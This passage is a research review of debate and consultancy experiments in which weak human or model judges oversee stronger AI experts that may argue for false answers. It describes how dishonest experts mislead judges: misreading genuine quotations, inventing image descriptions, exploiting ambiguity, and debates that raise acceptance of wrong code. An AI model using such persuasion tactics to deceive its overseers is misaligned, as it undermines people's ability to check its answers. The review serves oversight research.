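Warning judges is an obvious remedy if defences make them too agreeable, and Elasky and colleagues already did this in their main prompt for programming problems. They told the judge to treat the expert's defence as biased and to trace an example through the program before deciding. They also required a concrete failing input before the judge could call a program wrong, and told the judge to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

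Removing all of these instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.746 on solutions alone and from 0.692 to 0.774 with a defence. Elasky and colleagues think the instructions had made it more likely to overrule correct solutions. The shorter prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, perhaps in part because it returned more verdicts in an unreadable format. A general warning seems to change how often a judge accepts solutions without reliably making it better at telling right from wrong.

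Using a more capable judge helped much more than adding the defence. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the expert, and kept the original prompt, macro-F1 on solutions alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801. Adding the defence raised it only to 0.805. Across both judges and both prompts, the defence raised macro-F1 by between 0.004 and 0.032 on these problems.

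Adding a second independent consultant did not help either. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the weaker judge, Qwen3-4B, had a macro-F1 of 0.694 with one consultant and 0.638 with two, while the stronger judge's performance did not change significantly.

### Should the expert choose its own side?

Researchers argue about baselines because, under the deference model, the same judge can look harmed or helped depending on the value of c the experimenter picks. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that experiments should let the expert choose which answer to argue for, even if it may be trying to deceive.

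In Roger's proposal, the developer trains the expert by rewarding it according to how strongly the judge believes it, so the expert learns to pick whichever side it can argue more convincingly. After training, the developer takes the expert's choice as the answer and no longer consults the judge. If the best argument for the truth is more convincing than the best argument for the falsehood, an expert that wants to mislead still gets more reward by telling the truth. Assigned consultancy needs the same condition to beat chance, so Roger concludes that assigned consultancy is hardly any safer. The exception is when the two arguments are equally convincing. A deceptive expert can then get every answer wrong, whereas assigned consultancy would be right half the time, which is no better than chance.

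Open consultancy may beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose true arguments are more convincing on average by a fifth of a standard deviation, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument is mostly noise that the expert can't predict. In a debate, a judge comparing one true argument with one false one picks the true one only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, an expert trained on many questions learns that true arguments are more convincing on average, so it argues for the truth every time.

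Roger also points out that assigning an expert a side discourages honest work. If a question requires a long calculation, an expert with an assigned answer has a reason not to calculate in front of the judge, because half the time the result will contradict that answer. An expert that can choose its answer can calculate first and then defend the result.

One of the two main objections in the replies to *Open consultancy* comes from a researcher involved in the earlier debate and consultancy experiments. The researcher argued that when simple deference already scores 90%, there is little room to see whether a supervision method adds anything, and that an effect is easier to detect when starting from 50%. On this view, the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the debaters also choose their answers. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers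 who want to know whether debate works, but still thought the comparison should be with the strongest alternative when the question is how best to use an untrusted expert.

The commenter also objected to the assumption that T exceeds F. The commenter could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might accept it either way. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two arguments, which may favour the true one, but a judge who hears a single consultant can't compare them. If false arguments are more convincing, letting a deceptive expert choose its side is the worst option, because it will choose the false side every time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, but said that when and on which tasks this begins to matter is an empirical question.

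The disagreement continued in 2026, when a reader of *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that its experts never had to argue for something they thought false. The reader said that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case, and that otherwise researchers are only "playing around with scaffolding methods". Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats under training.

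Researchers can resolve part of this dispute by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong experts, as Kenton and colleagues did for open consultancy. Readers can then calculate the judge's overall accuracy using their own estimate of how often the expert is right. Suppose a judge scores 85% when the expert is right and 45% when it is wrong. Its overall accuracy is 65% with an expert that is right half the time and 81% with one that is right 90% of the time. If the judge scores 70% alone, reading the expert's argument improves its accuracy when the expert is right more than 62.5% of the time.

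Judges resisted assigned falsehoods better than the consultant's own mistakes, so a figure from assigned consultancy probably overstates how well a judge would handle an expert that is sincerely wrong. It may be an even poorer guide to how a judge would handle an expert trained to deceive. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy with a trained expert would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on questions about hidden stories. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues trained their experts to persuade the judge, so their results don't show whether an expert trained that way would learn to choose the true answer.

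## Does debate help when the experts can read a text the judge cannot?

A judge that hears only one expert can't easily tell what that expert has left out. In a debate, the opposing expert has a reason to point it out. Researchers have mostly tested this with reading comprehension, where the experts read a long text and the judge sees only the debate.

Most of these studies used a test called *QuALITY*. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it from multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. To find the hard questions, they gave five people 40 seconds each to skim or search the passage, and 5 more seconds to answer. A question counted as hard if most of the five got it wrong. Debate researchers usually keep two of the four options: the right answer and a wrong one that tempted readers.

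### How a quotation carries evidence

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes arguments that writers produced for the right and wrong answers to a question about a story. In the story, an alien ship is carrying off a group of people, and the question asks what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both sides quote the ship saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer treats this line as a hint about bounty hunters. A reply then quotes another line: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." After reading that, even someone who has never seen the story can largely rule out the bounty hunters.

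Quotations help the judge only if they are real. Khan and colleagues had debaters put tags around their quotations. A program then searched the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled each quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told judges in the prompt to trust only verified quotations, although model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway. Without such a check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

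The check shows only that the quoted words appear in the story. The bounty-hunter argument would pass it because the quotation is genuine, even though the interpretation is wrong. The judge needs an opponent to find the line that gives the context.

### Two null results with human judges

In the first experiments, the judge could also see the passage but did not have enough time to read it. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 professional writers to defend right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

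The judges were 194 online workers with 90 seconds per question. They always had the full passage, and in some conditions they also had both sides' quotations, with or without the arguments. The table shows the judges' accuracy, split by who had found the wrong option tempting when Pang and colleagues built the test.

| Who found the wrong option tempting | Passage only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
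|---|---|---|---|
| People who skimmed the passage | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| People who read all of it | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, but adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Judges may have paid little attention to the arguments, since they typically spent 57 seconds on a question with arguments and 54 seconds on one with only quotations. In a later survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, some of them after being misled.

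The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the misleading arguments. Parrish and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which new writers replied to the existing arguments. They also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them five minutes per judgment. Every judge saw the passage and the quotations, so the experiment measured only what the arguments added.

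Again, the arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the replies. They could abstain, and did so on 7–8% of questions. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments to reward abstaining if unsure, judges gave wrong answers roughly 13–14% of the time, with or without arguments.

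Bad writing doesn't seem to be the reason. Raters who had read the stories gave the arguments and replies an average score above 7 out of 10, and found that 85–90% of the replies addressed the opposing argument. But they noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were a matter of interpretation. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make this test especially difficult for debate.

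### Taking the story away from the judge

Michael and colleagues kept the reading test but did not let the judge see the story. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team, as both debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, decided whether to continue, and could ask questions.

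Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies. Michael and colleagues did not separately measure unaided judges' accuracy, but it was probably close to 50% because their judges started out almost undecided. Debate's lead over consultancy is less certain than its lead over guessing. The difference between debate and consultancy had a p-value of 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges. The team also started collecting consultancies months after the first debates, when the group of participants had changed.

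Judges did better in debates than in consultancies even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%, so the amount of text can't explain the result. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which suggests that debate helps because an opponent who knows the story can quote that evidence.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident judges were when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of that. Consultancy judges chose the right answer 74% of the time, but confident mistakes lowered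 their average score so much that they would have done better by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its lead: judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater, quoting only about a third as much new text per round as the humans did. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human did. This partly explains why consultancy looked safer with GPT-4.

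### Language models as judges

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) tested versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. Earlier models had struggled to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. On 500 questions, the judge's accuracy was 67.2% without the statements and 73.1% with them.

Radhakrishnan then trained the debater to write arguments that moved the judge towards its side, and the judge to pick the right answer. The judge's accuracy rose to 77.7%. A control judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at 67.0%, so the improvement did not come only from better guessing based on the question and options.

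The gain over the unaided baseline was much smaller than in Michael and colleagues' debates, partly because the baseline was much higher. Some QuALITY passages are magazine articles about real subjects, and many of the stories are in the public domain, so a language model may be able to answer some questions before the debate starts.

Khan and colleagues used only science-fiction stories and measured judges' accuracy with no help, with each kind of expert help, and with the full story. GPT-4-Turbo played the experts. Debates lasted three rounds, and a consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so judges read about the same amount in a consultancy as in a debate.

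| What the judge sees | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story, no debate | 92.5% | about 89% |

The model judge's accuracy was 48% with no help, 76% with debate and 92.5% with the story, so debate closed about 63% of the gap between having no help and having the story. Consultancy closed about 13%.

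The main figures for debate and consultancy come from only 47 questions. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for model judges on 400 questions, and debate again beat both consultancy and no help. The human figures are harder to compare. Because people remember stories, the unaided human judges answered a different set of 24 questions. The 89% comes from the original QuALITY readers, whose questions were filtered less strictly, so people with the story would probably have scored somewhat higher on the questions used here.

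Human judges also knew fairly well when to trust their verdicts. In debates that they only read, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. GPT-4-Turbo tended to be overconfident. It also favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped, so Khan and colleagues limited the word count and judged every debate in both orders.

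### More persuasive debaters

A skilled debater might make the truth clearer or make a lie more convincing. To find out which effect is larger, Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. One of their methods was *best-of-N sampling*, where a model writes N versions of an argument (up to 32) and another model that hasn't seen the story picks the most convincing.

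They held a tournament and gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of the time. Debaters argued both sides of each question, so no debater gained from being assigned the easier answer. The rating can be calculated without knowing the correct answers because it depends only on which debater the judge believes.

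Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. Khan and colleagues then had copies of the same debater argue against each other on new questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often GPT-4-Turbo picked the right answer. Human judges also did worse with two lower-rated debaters than with the best one.

In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true answers, so picking the most convincing of many attempts mainly improved their defence of false ones. Debaters could improve just as much at defending false answers, but their opponents improved too.

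This looks encouraging for training AI systems by having them win debates, but persuasiveness may not have directly improved the judges' accuracy. Stronger debaters used longer quotations, and more of their quotations passed the check, so their judges also had better evidence. Debaters assigned a false answer were also at a disadvantage, because models trained to be honest often conceded, although Khan and colleagues reduced this by choosing tempting wrong answers and revising the prompts. Radhakrishnan, whose debaters wrote only one statement each, found no strong link between the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy.

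### Why did Parrish and colleagues find no gain?

Michael and colleagues point out that their judge could not read the story, but could ask questions and continue the debate until satisfied. Their debaters may also have been more skilled. Later experiments make some of these explanations for their result less likely.

Debates don't seem to need to be long. Radhakrishnan's judge gained from single statements with no replies. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. Judges also don't seem to need to ask questions, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were just as accurate when they only read a finished debate.

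Debater skill may affect whether debate beats consultancy, but it doesn't easily explain why one group found a gain over unaided judges and the other didn't. Michael and colleagues' judges still reached 78% accuracy with GPT-4 debaters, even though they rated these debaters worse than the human ones at using evidence and answering their opponents.

Access to the text is therefore the most likely explanation. Parrish and colleagues' judges could already answer about two-thirds of the questions correctly by searching the passage, and the quotations showed them where to look, so the arguments could add little. Judges who cannot read the story do little better than guessing on their own and depend on the experts for every fact. In the tasks where Kenton and colleagues hid the article from the judge, judges were also more accurate with debate than without help.

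The comparisons also differed. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had both sides' arguments with judges who had none, while Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert lied half the time. Debate might have beaten consultancy in Parrish and colleagues' setup too, but they didn't test it. None of these experiments varied only access to the text, so the explanation rests on comparing experiments that also differed in their judges, questions and time limits.

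### When the judge has the text

In Khan and colleagues' study, reading a debate raised the judge model's accuracy from 48% to 76%, but reading the story instead raised it to 92.5%. Debate's gain therefore depended heavily on hiding the story, and for a judge that could read it, the experts' debate was a poor substitute.

The judge with the full story saw no debate, so this comparison doesn't show whether a debate would have helped it. It had little room to improve, since it was wrong on only 7.5% of questions.

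Khan and colleagues also tried debate on tests without hidden information. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than the best way of prompting GPT-4 directly on nine of ten tests, all except TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. When Claude 2, a weaker judge, read debates between GPT-4 models, it did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments. Another possible reason is that models often couldn't build a persuasive case for a wrong answer in subjects such as mathematics, so the debates were not a very good test of the method.

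### Hiding an image

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) hid an image, rather than a story, from the judge. Their experts were four vision-language models, which process both images and text, with about 7 billion parameters each. The judge was a text-only reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The questions covered perception, mathematics with diagrams, and college-level subjects.

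Each expert defended the answer it had chosen, and two experts debated only when they disagreed. The debates had no checked quotations because the source was an image. The judge read each expert's description of the image, along with two rounds of arguments. The table shows accuracy on the questions where the named expert disagreed with another.

| Expert | Judge after debate | Judge after consultancy | Debate's lead over consultancy | Expert alone |
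|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 12.8 points | 30.7% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 7.0 points | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 3.3 points | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 0.6 points | 55.0% |

Debate did best in every row, but its lead over consultancy shrank from 12.8 points with the weakest expert to 0.6 points with the strongest. Part of the benefit with a weak expert comes from adding a second, usually better, expert. On questions where Qwen2.5-VL disagreed with another model, a judge who always believed Qwen2.5-VL would have been right 55% of the time. The debate judge did 5.5 points better than that.

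The baseline in this table is the expert's accuracy, not the judge's accuracy without help. A text-only model can sometimes guess the answer to a question about an image from the wording and options, so we can't tell from these figures how much the debate helped the judge. The judge was also much larger than the experts and had been trained to reason step by step, so the "weak" judge may have been the better reasoner. On a geometry problem, for example, it may have taken the measurements from the experts' descriptions and done the mathematics better than they could.

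Adhikari and Lapata warn that a fluent expert can mislead the judge by inventing image descriptions, which the judge cannot check. The judge was prompted to check whether each expert's arguments matched that expert's own description of the image, but arguments can match a description that is wrong.

### Missing evidence or better reasoning?

Khan and colleagues ran experiments in which the experts could only quote the hidden story, could only argue, or could do both. GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate as a judge with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate because the arguments helped the dishonest side more. This suggests that *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) is wrong to say that hiding the text "forces the judge to decide solely based on the quality of the arguments".

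Parrish and colleagues found the same pattern in hurried human judges, who did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. In Khan and colleagues' study, 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

When human judges got a debate wrong, the usual problem was again missing evidence. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of these cases the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly. The judge had missed something or misread the debate in 25% of cases, but had made an invalid leap of logic in only 2%. (A single mistake could have several causes.)

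Debaters can do something useful by finding the few relevant lines in a long text. Michael and colleagues' debaters did this well enough that judges needed to see only 3.5% of the story. This kind of help could be useful to a supervisor who has no time to read thousands of pages. Having an opponent also matters, because judges in consultancy saw more of the text but got a one-sided selection.

The judge also has to do some reasoning. When several models judged the same debates, the more capable ones were more accurate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got noticeably worse as debates went beyond two rounds. But the judge already has this reasoning ability before the debate. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so it could work out most of the answers once it had the facts.

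These gains are therefore good evidence that debate can extract facts from experts who may be lying, provided that something can check the quotations. But once someone has quoted the line about the ship's masters, the judge needs no special skill to reject the bounty hunters. A judge reading a proof, by contrast, may be unable to recognize an error even when an expert points to it.

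## Does debate help when the judge sees everything the experts see?

When the judge can already see the whole problem, the experts can add only reasoning, or facts that they remember and the judge does not. No program can check a remembered fact the way it checks a quotation, so the judge must either trust it or decide whether it sounds plausible. People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves will often be in this position.

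### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of debate in which the judge sees everything the experts see. They turned nine existing tests into two-option questions and used 128 questions from each. Six of the tests hid nothing from the judge. In the other three, only the experts saw the source text, which was a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or a specialist's explanation of the answer to a science question.

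| Task | What the judge chooses between |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Two Python programs that solve a school mathematics problem |
| PrOntoQA | Two chains of logical reasoning |
| MMLU | Two answers to a school or college question |
| GPQA | Two answers to a very hard science question |
| TruthfulQA | Two answers to a question that invites a common misconception |
| MMMU | Two answers to a college question with an image |

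Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In each round, each debater wrote four versions of its argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images. All of these models are now far behind the best available.

On the five text tasks where the judge saw everything the experts saw, GPT-3.5 was the only judge that was clearly more accurate after a debate than alone (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate alone. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy (p = 0.11).

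Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates. Unlike the other three judges, it also gained nothing on the tasks with a hidden article. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its result provides little evidence about supervising a stronger model. For the remaining two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. The gain for GPT-3.5 may be due to chance. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, at least one of four independent tests would still give p < 0.05 about 19% of the time.

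Of the four judges, Gemma 7B was the furthest behind the debaters, so it is the closest match to a person supervising a far more capable system. Leaving it out is still reasonable if the question is whether debate can ever work.

On two of the tasks, debate could add little because the answer options already contained the reasoning, and the debaters could only comment on it. In GSM8K, the options were complete programs. In PrOntoQA, one option was a correct chain of reasoning and the other was a copy with "is" and "is not" swapped. Even without a debate, the judge could read a correct worked solution and compare it with a wrong one.

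### Judges that miss a correct refutation

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA cases, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that point.

In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates, by contrast, human judges' mistakes usually came from missing evidence and rarely from bad logic. The comparison is rough because one group of judges was human and the other was a model. Still, the case for debate assumes that a judge can recognise a refutation, and the strongest of the four judges sometimes could not do so on these logic questions.

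On TruthfulQA, six of the 12 errors came from ambiguous questions, where the dishonest debater chose a reading that made its answer look right. In two other cases, the debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. Only one of the 12 was a logical error by the judge.

Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three, even though neither side can reply to the other in a one-round debate. If rebuttals helped judges much, the extra rounds should have improved accuracy. Showing the judge up to six worked examples of judging made no significant difference either.

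Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no significant difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge that does its own reasoning may ignore the experts' better reasoning. They also suspect that developers had trained these models mostly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate was unfamiliar to them. If so, training a judge on debates might reveal a benefit that prompting alone does not.

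### What an opponent changes

Debate compares more favourably with consultancy, and Kenton and colleagues made this comparison in a second way. They took their existing debates and noted which side Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen if asked directly. This method, which they call *open debate*, imitates a system in which one expert chooses its answer and an opponent has to argue for the other.

Judges were slightly less accurate in open debate than in open consultancy when the expert chose the right answer, but much more accurate when the expert chose the wrong one. Adding an opponent therefore made judges less willing to believe the expert in both cases, especially when the expert was wrong.

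Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the expert is wrong. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, Gemini 1.5 Pro would mostly have chosen the right answer, so extra doubt was usually misplaced. The weaker judges were less accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy, and the strongest judge did about equally well in both. But developers who use the verdicts to train the expert might accept somewhat lower accuracy to reward fewer of its errors.

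### Stronger debaters

Kenton and colleagues also varied the debaters, using Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of which picked the best of four attempts. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them. Kenton and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from the verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had done.

All five debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. On tasks with a hidden article, debates between higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts. On text tasks with nothing hidden, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less across debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge depends less on the debaters when it can see the whole problem. Picking the best of four arguments seemed to make Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate.

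A smaller set of experiments later in 2024 gave similar results on GSM8K. The researchers generated wrong answers and supporting proofs for 100 problems. Seven models then wrote one-turn arguments for four judges: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Debate slightly outperformed assigned consultancy but did not consistently beat the unaided judge. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

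The ratings in those experiments had little to do with the debaters' mathematical ability. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters, and the GPT-4o judge ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. If judges partly reward a familiar style, a debater can become more persuasive without giving better reasons.

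Models were also sometimes poor at defending wrong answers. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to have people who could not program judge debates about code. The judges saw a function and an input, and had to decide which of two outputs was correct. The researchers ran two pilots and then dropped the project in that form, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Weak arguments for wrong answers should make judging easier, so they don't explain why debate failed to help in the other experiments. But if debate did help judges against such debaters, that would be little evidence that it works against skilled liars.

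### Training the judge

Kenton and colleagues suggested that judges need practice, and *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* gave that idea some support the same year. For each MMLU-Pro question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option. Two debaters then argued over three turns, one for that option and one for the right one.

The judges were fine-tuned on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers. For comparison, a "blind" judge was trained on the same 500 questions and answers without the debates, like the control judge in Radhakrishnan's experiment. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 new questions. "Best of four" means another copy of GPT-4o chose the best of four attempts at each turn.

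| Judge | Blind | Debaters of the same model as the judge | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.85% | | |

The GPT-3.5 judge gained 4 to 6 points from debates between copies of GPT-4o, compared with about half a point from debates between copies of GPT-3.5. This is some of the best evidence that a debate can give the judge reasoning it lacks.

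GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debaters no stronger than itself, about three-quarters of what it gained from GPT-4o, so most of its improvement didn't require a more capable expert. The debates may have helped partly by giving the judge step-by-step reasoning to read, since the debaters reasoned privately before each reply, whereas the blind judge seems to have answered straight away. Letting the blind judge reason before answering would test this.

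With GPT-4o debaters, GPT-4o mini scored 79.25% as the judge, almost as high as the 79.8% that the fine-tuned GPT-4o scored alone. Someone who trusted GPT-4o could have got about the same accuracy by asking it directly. But the judge could not defer to it, because copies of GPT-4o were defending both answers.

The benefit seems to depend on how the judge is trained. Without fine-tuning, a GPT-3.5 judge never beat the blind judge, whichever model was debating, though the comparison is a little unfair because the blind judge had been fine-tuned. The choice of training debates also mattered. When they came from debaters ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the judge did no better than the blind one, perhaps because it had learned to ignore the debates.

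The fine-tuned judge was also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. A reader pointed out that the judge had been trained only on GPT-4o's debates, so it might do worse with weaker debaters because their writing was unfamiliar. The study's author replied that the debaters' ratings stayed roughly the same with an untrained judge. That supports the ratings, but the accuracy figures still come from a judge trained only on GPT-4o's debates.

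Training a judge this way also requires questions with known answers. A developer who wanted to supervise work that nobody can check would have to train the judge on easier questions and hope that the skill carried over. The study did not test whether it would, because its test questions came from the same source as its training questions.

### When both experts can be wrong

In a two-option question, one answer is always right, which gives the judge a clue that a real supervisor lacks. Elasky and Nakasako removed this clue in February 2026 by having experts write their own solutions and asking the judge to label each one as correct or incorrect. The judge could accept both or reject both.

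The experiments used programming problems and ARC-AGI visual puzzles. In one set, GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and in the other, Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The experiments compared seven formats. In six, the judge saw one or two solutions, either alone, with a separate defence from each expert, or with a debate. In the seventh, the judge answered the question by itself.

In nearly every case, the judge did at least as well seeing only the experts' solutions as it did seeing their arguments too. On the programming problems, it did significantly better with the solutions alone than with either kind of debate (p < 0.001). Elasky and Nakasako conclude that any gain over the judge answering alone came from seeing a stronger model's answers, and that the arguments added nothing measurable.

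Debates led the judge to accept more wrong answers. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano accepted wrong programs when it saw two solutions.

| What the judge sees | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|
| Two solutions | 30% |
| Two solutions, each with a separate defence | 39% |
| Two solutions and a debate | 90% |

Debate hurt accuracy mainly when both programs were wrong. In those cases, the judge was right 62% of the time with separate defences and 11% with a debate. Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that a judge watching two confident experts answer each other's objections concludes that at least one must be right. They also found early signs that judges lean towards labelling both solutions correct.

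They then compared individual verdicts with and without the arguments. Separate defences changed only 4.6% of the verdicts. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Debate therefore made about 16 verdicts in every 100 wrong and corrected about 5, a net loss of about 11 points.

The test itself may account for part of the 90% figure. GPT-5-mini's two attempts were both right on 82% of the programming problems, so relatively few wrong programs were left to catch. In the original version of the test, 171 of the 1,140 problems also had broken checks and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing them raised the accuracy of judges' verdicts by 20 to 25 points. Any remaining faulty checks would tend to fail both experts' programs even when the programs were right, and a judge that correctly accepted them would be counted as fooled. This could make debate look worse than it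 is, but faulty checks would have to be common to explain a rise from 30% to 90%.

Debate also did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won in one. It won on the ARC-AGI puzzles when one expert proposed a solution, another criticised it, and each speech was chosen as the best of four attempts. The judge's accuracy there was as follows.

| | One attempt at each speech | Best of four | Change |
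|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% | +7.5 points |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% | −3.0 points |

Better speeches helped debate 10.5 points more than they helped consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako see this as a hint that training the debaters could improve debate's results, though they call the idea speculative. On the programming problems, two comparisons went slightly the other way. Debate's one win was on ARC-AGI, and even there the judge did as well with the simplest option, seeing only the solutions, as with the best of the other formats.

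On the hardest questions, debate with one proposer produced a correct final answer 18.4 points more often than consultancy, but consultancy still produced more accurate verdicts. Debates also helped the researchers. When the experts disagreed about a program, the debate often exposed a real ambiguity in the instructions or a broken check, which led Elasky and Nakasako to repair the test. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues got more favourable results with a critic that objects to a proposed solution.

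### A much larger gain, with much more computation

*VeRA (2026)*, a paper on producing verified reasoning data, reports a far more positive result. It compares one GPT-5.2 judge with a debate system on 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 73.1% for the single judge and 87.7% for the debate system. The number of wrong answers accepted fell from about 25 with the single judge to 3 with debate, the opposite of what Elasky and Nakasako found. The debate system also rejected fewer right answers, 21 compared with about 28.

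The gain is partly due to a low baseline. Only 58 of the 195 answers were right, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 70.3%, almost as much as GPT-5.2 did. The debate system scored clearly higher than 70.3%.

However, the debate system used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one. *VeRA* attributes the gain to the whole system, including the extra computation. Comparing the system with a majority vote over 25 independent verdicts from GPT-5.2 would show how much of the gain came from debate. GPT-5.2 was also one of the leading models at the time, so the result is better evidence about how a strong model can check answers carefully than about whether a weak model can follow a stronger one's arguments.

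### Letting the experts agree

If weak judges struggle to choose between opposing arguments, we can give them less to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts try to settle their disagreement before the judge decided. In each round, both experts identified the *crux*, the premise or step on which they differed. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed, or after five rounds.

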